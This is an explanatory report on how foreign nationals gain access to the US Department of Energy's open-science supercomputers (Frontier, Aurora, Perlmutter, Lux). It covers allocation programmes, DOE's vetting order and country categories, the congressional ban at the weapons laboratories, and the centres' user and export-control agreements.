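# Foreign national access to the US Department of Energy's open-science supercomputers

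## The three computing centres and who may apply to use them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs three large unclassified computing centres at its national laboratories in Berkeley, California; Argonne, outside Chicago; and Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Scientists of many nationalities use these public research facilities, often remotely from abroad. Because the machines can also train AI models, some members of Congress want DOE to bar nationals of China and other adversary countries. Defenders of the present system prefer to keep vetting people individually.

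Each centre is a user facility, a government-funded research site open to outside researchers, who normally gain access through a review of their proposals. All three belong to DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research.

### The machines

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, serves the widest range of projects. Its flagship has been Perlmutter. The successor, Doudna, will have more than ten times Perlmutter's performance, according to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer*, and DOE wants it for AI training and simulation. A smaller pilot system reached Berkeley in January 2026 so that NERSC and the vendor, Dell, could practice assembling and installing the machine. Berkeley Lab (2026) planned to deploy the full system late that year.

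Argonne's centre runs Aurora, an exascale computer, meaning it can perform a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer’s impact on science* describes how scientists there already combine AI with simulation on problems ranging from brain mapping to aircraft design. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* sets out an October 2025 plan for Argonne to receive two much bigger AI systems. Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training), would arrive during 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, would follow later. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such systems, found it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located.

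The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) has Frontier, which ranked first in the May 2022 TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, it has about 9,400 nodes (individual computers), each with four AMD GPUs. In November 2026 Oak Ridge opened a second machine, Lux. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes it as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to build a national AI platform for science on DOE's laboratories. Lux has far fewer GPUs than Frontier, a little over 4,000, but they are newer, and OLCF rates the machine at 20 exaflops (20 quintillion calculations a second) for low-precision AI training. It entered the November 2026 TOP500 at number 14. Oak Ridge's next large system, Discovery, is due in 2028, according to ORNL, the laboratory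 that houses OLCF.

Frontier and Aurora rank third and fourth on the TOP500 list, behind China's LineShine and El Capitan, a machine at an American weapons laboratory, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). The standard TOP500 test uses the high-precision arithmetic that simulation needs. On a companion test in mixed precision, which is closer to what AI training requires, Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops and Frontier 11.4. These results show that the science machines are also AI machines, and DOE advertises this overlap. When the department announced Doudna in 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called AI "the Manhattan Project of our time". The overlap and DOE's promotion of it make it harder to argue that these are scientific instruments like any other.

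### How researchers get time

The centres allocate time in node-hours (one node used for one hour). Frontier's 9,400 nodes could in principle supply about 82 million a year. Open-science researchers compete for time at the centres, mostly through three programmes, rather than buying it.

The largest allocation programme at Argonne and Oak Ridge is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). The two centres usually award around 60 percent of the time on their main machines through it. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and the centres judge whether the applicant's software can use a machine that size effectively. Researchers at universities, companies and government laboratories in any country may apply, with or without DOE funding.

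DOE itself selects the projects for the second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and favours work close to its energy mission. ASCR is the department's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. The programme covers all three centres, and it also does not require applicants to have a DOE grant. The centre directors keep a further share of computing time for smaller or more urgent projects, including those from newcomers who need to test their software before competing for a larger award.

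NERSC distributes most of its time through its own yearly round, the Energy Research Computing Allocations Process, in which Office of Science programme managers decide who receives it. DOE funding does matter here: a project with an Office of Science grant qualifies automatically, while others have to show that their work serves the office's mission. This condition applies to the project, regardless of its members' nationality, so a Chinese doctoral student in an American group with a DOE grant clearly meets it.

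Foreign institutions lead some of the work on these machines. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), Oak Ridge's annual report to DOE on its own performance, includes two examples among the year's highlights. One is a molecular simulation run on Frontier by a team under Giuseppe Barca of the University of Melbourne, which was 1,000 times the size and speed of any earlier simulation of its kind, according to the report. The other is a climate model from a team led by KAUST, a Saudi university. The report also has an example of the other half of the dispute, in which scientists used Frontier to train an AI model that proposed synthetic versions of an enzyme.

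An award of computing time goes to a project, whose leader then names the people who will work on it. Every foreign national among them must pass DOE's access review before logging in, so someone on a winning proposal may still be refused an account. Under NERSC's appropriate use policy, dated January 2019, foreign nationals may generally use the centre from inside the United States or from abroad, but US regulations may rule out citizens of sanctioned or embargoed countries, people affiliated with restricted organisations, and certain named individuals.

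### What "open science" commits a project to

Open-science work is unclassified research whose results the researchers mean to publish. NERSC takes the strictest line. Its policy confines the centre to research intended for open scientific journals and forbids proprietary results. It also excludes:

- classified or controlled military information
- software and data under export control, including the arms-trade rules known as ITAR
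- personally identifiable information and protected health information
- any military or defence end use

A later clause of the same policy allows for material covered by the second and third of these with NERSC's prior written approval.

The policy commits teams to publishing their results, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to release their working data, their software or the weights of a model they have trained (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). An open-science machine therefore holds a good deal that the public cannot yet see. How much this matters depends on what a colleague or an intruder could copy before the paper appears.

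Although Oak Ridge is an open-science centre, it can run restricted engineering and publishable astrophysics on the same machine. The security controls on Frontier permit export-controlled software and data, according to OLCF, and Lux has the same level of control. Abraham and colleagues list Frontier's discretionary projects for 2024 under two enclaves, "moderate" and "enhanced". An enclave is a part of a computing system kept separate so that only approved users can reach its data.

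Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for proprietary work, for which the customer pays and may keep the results private. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or 5 percent of the machine's yearly supply. In OLCF's example, that is enough to run jobs on 3,200 GPUs for eighteen days. AMD, which is paying for part of Lux, will use some of the proprietary half itself and offer some to partners it chooses.

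"Open science" therefore describes the terms of an award rather than a fixed property of a building or computer. An argument that holds for NERSC, where all work on the machine is supposed to be for journal publication, may fail for Oak Ridge.

### The weapons laboratories

The computers that DOE uses to maintain nuclear weapons are separate from these centres, though people sometimes confuse the two in public argument. The weapons computers belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, and are at three other laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. El Capitan is at Livermore (insideHPC, *TOP500*, 2025), and NNSA (2026) has announced two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos.

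El Capitan and Frontier have nearly the same hardware, since both come from the same HPE Cray product line and use AMD chips, but they do different work and have different rules on who may come in. Congress has closed the three weapons laboratories to citizens of four countries. DOE carries out that ban through its access order of 31 March, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which governs unclassified access by foreign nationals both on site and remotely. The ban covers any facility of the three laboratories, as well as nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion, except for areas open to the general public. Only the Secretary of Energy or the head of NNSA can waive the ban, case by case, and must certify to the congressional defence committees that the visit serves US national security.

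Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge are not among the laboratories named in the ban. Barring Chinese nationals from Frontier would therefore require a new rule, which would apply to a facility whose stated purpose is to admit outside users.

### Four categories of country

The access order defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, which includes green-card holders. DOE's treatment of foreign nationals depends heavily on their country, and four overlapping labels for countries are in use.

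| Category | Who decides | Members | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive countries list | DOE's intelligence office, with other headquarters offices | Not given in the access order; includes every country in the rows below, plus "other designated countries" | Extra internal review |
| Country of risk | DOE's Under Secretary for Science, after consulting other officials | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in DOE funding notices of recent years | Stricter review for certain technologies |
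| State sponsor of terrorism | State Department | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as of 2025 | Approval at under-secretary level or higher, unless the person has a green card |
| Covered foreign nation | Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2025 | China, Russia, North Korea and Iran | No entry to the weapons laboratories without a waiver |

The State Department's list may change next, because President Trump ordered a review of Syria's designation in June 2025. If a person has ties to several countries, DOE applies the rules for the most restricted country.

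The Department of Energy defines "national" more broadly than ordinary usage does. For countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism, it counts anyone who was born in the country, is a citizen of it, works for an organisation based there or represents one. A Canadian citizen who was born in Shanghai and left as an infant is therefore a national of a country of risk, as is a French physicist employed by a Beijing university. The order does not apply to anyone who holds US citizenship, even alongside another. The ban at the weapons laboratories is narrower, covering citizens and agents of the four covered foreign nations, so birthplace alone would not exclude the Canadian. Anyone drafting a law to exclude "Chinese nationals" from the open-science centres would have to choose between these definitions, and the choice would determine whether many people with no present tie to China could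 use them.

The contents of the sensitive countries list are the hardest of the four to determine. In the access order, DOE gives public web addresses for the lists of countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism, but not for this one, which it describes as a tool for internal reviews. Versions that laboratories and universities have posted over the years included India, Israel and Taiwan, so being listed does not mean that the US government regards a country as an adversary.

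In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, DOE added South Korea to the lowest tier of the list, "other designated country", even though South Korea is a treaty ally that hosts some 28,000 American troops. The public learned of the listing only in March, when South Korean newspapers reported it and DOE confirmed it. The department said that the listing brought no new restrictions on scientific cooperation, though Korean visitors would go through an additional review. The listing took effect on 15 April.

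DOE never gave a full public explanation of the listing. South Korea's foreign ministry said it understood the cause to be security problems connected with a DOE laboratory, not a policy dispute. Commentators pointed to a case that DOE's inspector general had reported to Congress, in which a contractor at Idaho National Laboratory lost his job after trying to board a flight to South Korea with export-controlled reactor design software. No official has publicly tied the listing to that case. Seoul's industry minister raised the matter with Wright within days of the confirmation, and the two governments agreed to work towards a quick resolution. South Korea had previously spent more than a decade on the list, until its removal in 1994. The access order of March 2026 keeps the "other designated country" tier but doesn't name the countries in it, so it is unclear from the order whether South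 Korea is still included.

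## How a foreign researcher is vetted

When a team wins time on Frontier, its foreign members must still pass the vetting required by DOE's access order. The host laboratory handles most of the procedure. Contractors operate the laboratories at Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge, and DOE applies the order to them by writing its requirements into their contracts. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago that also belongs to the Office of Science, had the new order in its contract on 2 April, just two days after DOE approved it.

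### Remote access counts as access

Much of the order concerns escorts, hosts and restricted areas, but it also covers researchers who only log in remotely. The Department of Energy (DOE) defines an access request as seeking permission to enter a site or to use DOE information or technologies, and the definition expressly includes remote access. "Technology" includes the use of scientific equipment. A foreign researcher who runs jobs on Perlmutter from an apartment in Munich therefore needs approval even if she never visits California. Under the previous order, DOE's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions* likewise confirmed that foreign nationals needed approval to use a department-owned network unless an exemption covered them.

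The exemptions don't help supercomputer users much. Nobody needs approval to receive DOE information that is already public, or that a laboratory has formally marked for publication, as long as it is not on a sensitive subject. Scientists from countries that have formally joined certain international projects, such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, can receive those projects' shared data. But these exemptions cover receiving information, while a supercomputer account lets its holder operate a machine. DOE also wrote special provisions into the order for research under a user agreement (the contract under which outside researchers use a facility), which would be unnecessary if such research were already exempt.

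According to Berkeley Lab, DOE gave higher education institutions a broader exemption from late 2017 until December 2019, when it revoked it. The exemption covered fundamental research, meaning research intended for publication, but only if the institution's foreign nationals were not using DOE facilities. It therefore did not exempt facility users from review, even if they planned to publish their work.

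Laboratories have some discretion in vetting people who never come on site. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that it applies the requirements to these people differently depending on the systems and information they will use.

### The request and the forms

The laboratory first prepares an access request. The request must identify the information or technology the person will use, give a reason for the access, name the DOE programme whose mission the access advances, and propose start and end dates. For a visitor, it must also specify which areas of the site the person will enter.

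The request must also state whether the work involves a "sensitive subject". That term covers anything under export control, any research area that DOE has marked as restricted in its risk matrix (a list of emerging technologies, explained below), and certain kinds of unclassified but protected information, such as details of critical energy infrastructure or of weaknesses in computer systems. A sensitive subject can lead to a background check and approval for a shorter period, even for a citizen of a close ally.

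Every foreign national has to provide contact details, passport numbers, present and past citizenships and any other names used. The other information DOE asks for depends on the country.

Researchers with no tie to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism submit a CV. It must list every job since age 18, every academic institution and degree, and all scientific specialties, with no gaps in the past ten years. They also sign a statement that the information is true and complete, and that false statements or omissions can bring criminal, civil and administrative penalties.

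Nationals of countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism complete a longer questionnaire with twelve fields:

1. Contact information: all email addresses and phone numbers, and any current US address.
2. Work experience: a full history for the past ten years, or since the age of 18 if that is shorter, plus the current supervisor's contact details.
3. Education: all institutions and degrees, plus contact details for the advisers of any PhD completed in the past ten years.
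4. Identification and citizenship, as for everyone else.
5. Areas of expertise in science and technology.
6. All published papers, with the names of coauthors.
7. Journals for which the person has acted as a peer reviewer in the past ten years.
8. All patents, American or foreign.
9. Whoever is sponsoring or funding the person's work in the United States.
10. Any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, including through talent programmes, which are state schemes for recruiting scientists.
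11. Any service, at any time, in the military, intelligence or security services of a country of risk.
12. Any immediate family members who work for the government of a country of risk, to the best of the person's knowledge.

The last three questions are imprecise. DOE does not define working for a government, so a Chinese applicant whose mother teaches at a state school has to guess whether to list her. They also refer only to countries of risk. A Cuban has to fill in the questionnaire because Cuba is a state sponsor of terrorism, but unless DOE also counts Cuba as a country of risk, a former Cuban army officer could truthfully answer no to the question about military service.

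Laboratory staff enter this information in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), DOE's national database of unclassified access by foreign nationals. Only US citizens may use FACTS. The approval must be in the system by the person's first day of access, and the laboratory has 15 days after the last day to record how the access ended. The possible outcomes include "denied" and "no show", so DOE should be able to count its refusals.

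### Indices checks

An indices check is a search of US agencies' records for information about a named foreign national. Laboratories request it through FACTS, and DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence coordinates it. The order does not name the agencies. But a federal statute on visitors to the weapons laboratories, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, defines the check as a review of information from the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI about someone's background, including any criminal history or evidence of espionage.

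The timing depends on nationality and subject. The laboratory must have the completed check before access begins for:

- every national of a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism, whatever the subject
- nationals of other countries on the sensitive countries list, with an exception for users
- anyone working on a sensitive subject, although people from non-sensitive countries may start before the check is complete at a site that does no classified work
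- anyone entering an area with tighter security than DOE's basic level of property protection

Someone from a non-sensitive country who works on a non-sensitive subject needs an indices check only if they will enter one of those more secure areas.

The exception for users applies to research under a user agreement at a user facility of the Office of Science, or of DOE's nuclear energy and critical minerals offices, unless the facility is at a weapons laboratory. Under the exception, the check on a national of an "other designated country" may finish after access has begun. If India is still on the sensitive countries list, an Indian astrophysicist could be running simulations at Argonne while agencies are still searching for her name, but her Chinese coauthor would have to wait for the check to finish.

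DOE attached this exception to its rule about nationality, not to its separate rule about sensitive subjects. On a plain reading, the Indian astrophysicist would also have to wait if her project used export-controlled code, which Oak Ridge's security controls allow on Frontier.

DOE recommends that laboratories submit requests at least 45 days ahead when the check has to come first. For people from sensitive countries, Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days, reports that reviews are taking almost that long, and offers no way to speed them up. It suggests allowing about 21 days for everyone else. For the weapons laboratories, the statute expresses Congress's view that agencies should finish these checks within 15 days.

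In exceptional or urgent cases, the official deciding on the request can ask for a counterintelligence consultation in place of the completed check, if both the head of DOE's local office and a senior counterintelligence officer agree. DOE does not allow this for job applicants or as a laboratory's standard procedure. For nationals of state sponsors of terrorism, the laboratory must wait 60 days after entering the request before using this option.

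A completed check is valid for two years, and FACTS automatically requests a new one if the approval lasts longer. Other laboratories can rely on a valid check, but they still decide access themselves. Berkeley Lab warns that someone it has approved may not be granted access elsewhere, and vice versa. A researcher whose project has time on both Aurora and Frontier therefore needs two approvals, but probably only one check.

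### Counterintelligence advice

Besides arranging the records search, DOE's counterintelligence officers advise on individual requests. They must advise before DOE approves any request from a national of a country of risk, including requests to use the computing centres. For nationals of other designated countries, DOE requires this advice except when the request is for a user facility, so the Indian astrophysicist could get her account without it. In all cases the officers consult a tiered list of "organisations of concern", which DOE's counterintelligence directorate keeps. It includes institutions that the department associates with foreign intelligence or with less conventional ways of collecting information, so an applicant's employer can count against them whatever their nationality.

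DOE can overrule the counterintelligence officer's advice, but a laboratory cannot do so on its own. If the laboratory's approving official disagrees with the officer about the risk, the decision passes to the head of DOE's local office. If that person also disagrees with the officer, the decision goes to the senior headquarters official responsible for the laboratory, in coordination with the director of the intelligence office. An under secretary settles any dispute between those two officials.

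Congress wrote some of this vetting into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, enacted in December 2024. Section 6432, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence*, covers nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who ask for access to the premises, information or technology of any national laboratory and do not work for DOE or the laboratory's contractor. It required the intelligence office to write a policy for assessing the risk these people pose, and the access order now serves as that policy. The office's director must also advise a laboratory whenever there is reason to think a particular visitor poses a counterintelligence risk.

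The same section requires DOE to report to Congress each quarter how many of these nationals each laboratory admitted, how many times the director gave advice, and how many times a laboratory acted against that advice. Those figures would resolve several questions in the dispute over access, but the statute only requires DOE to send them to the committees, not to publish them.

### The risk matrix and the exemption for users

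DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists emerging technologies that the department wants to protect but that no other control, such as classification or export law, covers. The order describes the matrix but does not reproduce it. In guidance on the previous order, DOE explained that "restricted" technologies are those coloured red in the matrix.

A request from a national of a country of risk for access to a restricted technology normally goes through an enhanced review. The laboratory and the head of DOE's local office first decide whether to pursue the request. If they do, the laboratory must explain how the access would benefit the United States, and the request goes up through headquarters to an under secretary or that official's designee. Working with partner agencies, the intelligence office also carries out "specialised enhanced vetting", a deeper background check that draws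 on the questionnaire.

Research under a user agreement at an Office of Science facility is exempt from the risk-matrix review, provided the facility is not at a weapons laboratory. All the order's other requirements still apply, including the questionnaire, the prior indices check and the counterintelligence advice.

Oddly, this means that a laboratory's own employees can face stricter vetting than outside users. Two Chinese citizens might want to work on the same restricted technology at Oak Ridge, one as a postdoctoral employee of the laboratory and the other as a university researcher with a user agreement. The employee would need an under secretary's approval and the deeper background check. The university researcher would need neither, even though the laboratory presumably knows outside users less well.

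The order is unclear about whether the exemption ends review against the matrix. Elsewhere in the order, DOE requires every approval to include that review, and the exemption removes only the review requirements "discussed below" it. Staff also have to consult the matrix to determine whether a subject is sensitive. The safest reading is that someone at the laboratory still checks the matrix, but a match no longer sends a user's request to Washington. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers private research. It does not mention publication, so a company that buys private time on Lux could perhaps benefit too, if it does its research under a user agreement. The exemption makes sense for open science, but it would then also cover work whose results never become public.

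### Approval, renewal and revocation

The head of DOE's local office can approve most requests and can delegate that authority to the laboratory director, who can reassign it to other employees. A member of the laboratory's own staff can therefore make the final decision on access for a Chinese or Russian user of one of the computing centres. Everyone who approves access must be a US citizen.

Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism go through a much stricter approval process unless they have a green card. The site approves the request first, and then the Secretary of Energy, the deputy secretary or an under secretary makes the final decision after consulting the intelligence office. After that approval, the laboratory can approve extensions of the same continuing access itself.

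An approval lasts at most two years for anyone who is from a country on the sensitive countries list or works on a sensitive subject, and up to four years for most others. No approval may outlast the person's lawful immigration status. That condition makes sense for visitors, but DOE does not explain how it applies to someone who logs in from abroad. Berkeley Lab tells its foreign employees and affiliates, including users, to expect a new review every two years or whenever their appointment changes.

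Each foreign national also has a host, an employee of the laboratory or DOE who understands the work well enough to follow what the person is doing. The host is responsible for the person's conduct and must report anything suspicious. Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism may not host foreign nationals, and nationals of countries of risk may not host anyone from a country on the sensitive countries list. DOE asks sites to keep the number of people per host reasonable but sets no numerical limit. For a remote user, the host can monitor only what project members report and what the computing centre's staff can see on its machines.

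Foreign nationals must report a change of employer within 30 days. If the laboratory learns something relevant from any source after access has begun, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke the access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to reach a final decision. It must consult the intelligence office before deciding, and it may revoke access if it finds someone deliberately misled it. The order does not require the laboratory to suspend an account while it decides, so a user could in principle keep working for a month after the information arrived.

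### What changed from the previous order

The access order, DOE Order 142.3C, replaced Order 142.3B of January 2021 but kept its basic design, including the indices checks, the tracking database and the enhanced review for restricted technologies.

The main difference for computer users is when the check must be complete. Under the old rules, as the Department of Energy explained them, a laboratory had to request a check before a sensitive-country national began work on a non-sensitive subject outside the weapons laboratories, but it did not have to wait for the result. Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism, including Iranians and North Koreans, already had to wait. For ordinary open-science computing, the change therefore mainly affects nationals of China and Russia. Under the new exception, users from other designated countries can still start before their checks are complete.

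DOE made this change some months before it issued the order. On 19 December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, told its staff that nationals of countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism now needed a completed check before arrival, with no exceptions. The lab also told staff that the vetting period for these nationals had grown from seven days to 45. Its notice already included the exception for users from other sensitive countries.

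Jefferson Lab's notice combines state sponsors of terrorism and countries of risk in one list, which includes Belarus. The State Department does not count Belarus as a sponsor of terrorism, so the laboratory must have understood it to be a country of risk, in addition to the usual four. DOE officials can change the list of countries of risk without Congress, and the notice suggests that they have. The laboratory's combined list also specifies Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

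The new order also requires more information than the old one. People who already had access provide the extra details only at their next renewal. If a laboratory approved a Russian user for two years shortly before the order took effect, she may not have to provide them until early 2028.

### What Congress has closed

Section 3112(c) of the fiscal 2025 defence act has barred citizens of the four covered foreign nations from the weapons laboratories since 15 April 2025. According to the text in PolicyRisk, the ban applies to a place only if it directly supports the work of NNSA and is located at a national security laboratory, a nuclear weapons production facility or a site that supports naval nuclear propulsion.

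The three computing centres do not meet the second condition because their hosts are science laboratories. The town of Oak Ridge has a weapons plant, Y-12, but it is a separate site. The ban applies only when both conditions hold, so it would not cover Frontier even if NNSA paid for some of the calculations run on it.

Congress deliberately limited the ban to NNSA laboratories. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that Senator Marco Rubio had proposed a similar restriction for all 17 DOE national laboratories. Congress did not adopt it and instead updated the screening of foreign visitors at all of them. The explanatory statement with the act also allowed DOE to partition mixed facilities, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, to exempt areas used for basic research from the ban.

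The waiver is demanding. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary of Energy has to certify to Congress not only that it serves national security but also that:

- the person will see no classified or restricted data
- DOE has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risk
- the background review found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence organisations of the four countries

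DOE's version of the ban, as written, is stricter than the statute. The statute lets the department admit green-card holders, and admit anyone to parts of a site that do no work for NNSA. The order mentions neither exception. Read literally, it bars a Chinese citizen with a green card from Los Alamos, which the statute does not require.

Another difference matters more for supercomputers. The statute forbids DOE to "admit" people to areas closed to the public, which suggests physical entry, while Section 6432 refers to premises, information and technology. If Congress only added the three science laboratories to the list of closed sites, a court might well conclude that a Chinese researcher could no longer enter the building but could still log in from home. A law meant to bar people from using the computers would have to mention remote access.

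Neither Congress nor DOE extended the ban to the computing centres over the following year. The fiscal 2026 defence act moved the existing provision to another part of the US Code, and the amendment notes in PolicyRisk record only the removal of some headings and a change to the margins. The Washington Times (2025) described the act's access limits as new and suggested that they applied to Energy Department facilities generally. It also reported restrictions on international nuclear inspectors from the four countries, although the statute expressly allows DOE to admit them. The act's intelligence division, as set out in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, has no section on access to the laboratories.

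DOE revised a group of operating directives in August 2026, but its announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), does not mention foreign nationals. Fermilab changed several entries in its contract on 18 August but left the access order as it was, and Berkeley Lab's guidance of 21 August still cites that order. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) reported that a bill appeared that month that would close every national laboratory to nationals of five countries.

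### Four applicants

For example, suppose four researchers belong to a project with time on one of the machines. None is a US citizen, and all four will work remotely under a user agreement on a subject that is not sensitive.

| Applicant | DOE category | Main form | Indices check | Final approval | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German in Munich | Non-sensitive country | CV | None | Laboratory | Four years |
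| Canadian citizen born in China | Country of risk | Questionnaire | Before access | Laboratory | Two years |
| Chinese citizen with a green card, at a US university | Country of risk | Questionnaire | Before access | Laboratory | Two years |
| Iranian doctoral student in Germany | State sponsor of terrorism and country of risk | Questionnaire | Before access | Under secretary or higher | Two years |

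The table applies when DOE has delegated ordinary approvals to the laboratory. It leaves out sanctions and export licensing requirements, which can bar someone the access order would allow.

**The German in Munich** has the easiest route if she was born in Germany and works for a German university. She sends her CV and passport details, and the laboratory can approve her without a search of agency records. If she took a part-time post at a university in Shanghai, that job alone would put her in the same category as her Chinese colleagues, and she would have to report it within 30 days. Place of birth can have the same effect. Many German citizens came from Russia with their families in the 1990s, and DOE treats one who was born in Omsk as a Russian national.

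A Canadian citizen who was born in China but has lived in Toronto since infancy must still complete the questionnaire, including the questions about foreign government money, military service and relatives in government jobs, and wait for the indices check. If his cousin was born in Toronto, works there and has parents employed by the Chinese government, she submits an ordinary CV, and nobody asks about her parents. If he had instead settled in Boston and become a US citizen, the order would not apply to him. DOE may use birthplace because it is easy to verify from a passport, but in this case he receives closer scrutiny than his cousin even though her ties to China are stronger.

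Jefferson Lab counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the test may also cover Canadians born there under British rule.

**The Chinese citizen with a green card** gets no benefit from it at this stage. Her American employer doesn't help either, because her Chinese citizenship outweighs it. Under the order, she therefore goes through the same steps as a Chinese citizen working at a university in Beijing, though her answers to the questionnaire would differ and her employer is less likely to be on the list of organisations of concern. The most likely effect on her is delay. If vetting takes the 60 days that Berkeley Lab advises allowing, she could lose about a sixth of a one-year allocation before her first job runs, unless her project leader files the request early. She no longer needs this vetting once she becomes a US citizen.

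**The Iranian doctoral student in Germany** falls into every restricted category, and his German university and residence permit don't change that. He completes the questionnaire and waits for the indices check. The laboratory has to support his request, and then an under secretary or someone more senior has to approve it. Iran conscripts men, so unless he has deferred or avoided service, he must also declare his time in the military of a country of risk, even if it was routine.

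His chances probably depend on whether the laboratory is willing to take a student's account to that level. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that nationals of state sponsors of terrorism are still barred from its site unless they meet certain exemption criteria. That is stricter than the order requires, though he is asking only for remote access. An Iranian classmate with a US green card would answer the same questions and wait for the same check, but the laboratory could approve her itself.

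## User agreements and export-control review of projects

A foreign researcher who passes DOE's vetting gets an account, but US export law and the centres' contracts with users and their employers limit what the researcher may run on it. Export law also defines foreigners differently from DOE, so how closely DOE vets someone does not determine whether that person needs an export licence.

### What the centres require

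At NERSC, the main contract is with the researcher's employer. Under NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the University of California, which operates Berkeley Lab, lets an institution's staff use the computers free of charge for five years at a time. The institution is responsible for what its staff do. Each user must also sign the appropriate-use policy, and NERSC can cut off anyone it judges to have broken it. Each project needs approval from NERSC's director or DOE, and its title and scope must be suitable for public release.

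The agreement gives trade secrets little protection. The US government receives unlimited rights in technical data that a project first produces or specifically uses at NERSC, so it may use the data for any purpose and let others do the same. Third-party software is exempt only if it is commercially available, licensed and unmodified. A company that uploads its own unpublished design methods does so at its own risk, even if it marks the files as proprietary.

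NERSC is less clear about export-controlled code. Its appropriate-use policy bans such code but also allows it with written approval. Under the user agreement, the laboratory can refuse approval at its sole discretion, and where the agreement and NERSC's policies differ, the more restrictive one applies. A project leader should probably assume the code is not allowed until NERSC agrees in writing. DOE and the laboratory may inspect any file to check compliance.

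Oak Ridge's security controls allow export-controlled work, and the laboratory screens every project for it. Under OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), the laboratory reviews the project description in each application, mainly against the rules of the State and Commerce departments. It does not process accounts until the principal investigator (the project's scientific leader) has signed the agreement. If the reviewers decide that a project is export-controlled, the principal investigator must work with the laboratory's Export Control Group, which sets requirements case by case.

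The reviewers see only a description of planned work, so they depend on the project leader to report later changes. The leader promises to keep all work within the approved scope and to tell OLCF if the scope changes, so that the laboratory can reassess the project. The leader also approves each member's account and reports when someone leaves. All users must reapply every year, more often than DOE repeats its vetting.

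Oak Ridge also expects the leader to identify any proprietary or sensitive information in the project. Employees of the laboratory's subcontractors may see that information while helping the team, unless the leader objects to a particular subcontractor.

According to *What you need to do* from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), each outside team member's home institution must sign a master agreement, and every member must sign an acknowledgement before submitting jobs. In ALCF's *Acknowledgement Form*, users agree to follow Argonne's rules on cyber-security and access to information, and to notify the centre if they leave the institution that signed for them.

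ALCF's *Request an account* has additional requirements for foreign users, who must provide a passport number, US immigration documents and a CV. Those without current authorisation must also submit form ANL-593, the laboratory's request for foreign national access. Users who log in from abroad may not have US immigration documents.

The ALCF (2026) terms dated 18 May also make the project leader, or a proxy, responsible for overseeing use, and forbid group accounts and the sharing of accounts or passcode tokens. A shared account would let an unvetted person work under a vetted colleague's name.

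### Which countries the centres name

The centres' published lists of barred countries do not match.

| Policy | Countries named | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC, 2007 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No access |
| NERSC, 2019 | None | US regulations "may prohibit" use by some people |
| OLCF, 2024 | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | No access |
| NCCS, for an Air Force weather system at Oak Ridge, undated | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Access "may be denied" |

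NERSC took its 2007 list of countries from the Commerce Department's Computer Tier IV category. NERSC also forbade work on behalf of people from those countries, so an American user could not run a job for a colleague in Iran. Project leaders had to report the citizenship of every foreign user. By January 2019 NERSC had replaced the list with general wording on sanctions.

General wording does not go out of date, but applicants cannot tell from it whether they are eligible. A list of countries is clearer but can become outdated when the law changes. For example, the weather-system policy still names Sudan, which the United States removed from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2020. That policy comes from the National Center for Computational Sciences (NCCS), the Oak Ridge division that also runs OLCF.

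Both Oak Ridge policies cite the regulation on licence exceptions for computers, which covers when an exporter may ship a computer abroad without a licence. That makes it a strange basis for refusing someone a remote account.

Under DOE's access order, an under secretary could approve the Iranian doctoral student in Germany, but Oak Ridge's agreement includes no such route. The agreement predates the current order by eighteen months, and OLCF may handle these cases differently now. Based on the published terms, though, he should apply elsewhere.

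None of the four policies names China or Russia. Chinese and Russian nationals can use the centres if they pass DOE's vetting and no sanction or other restriction applies to them or their employers.

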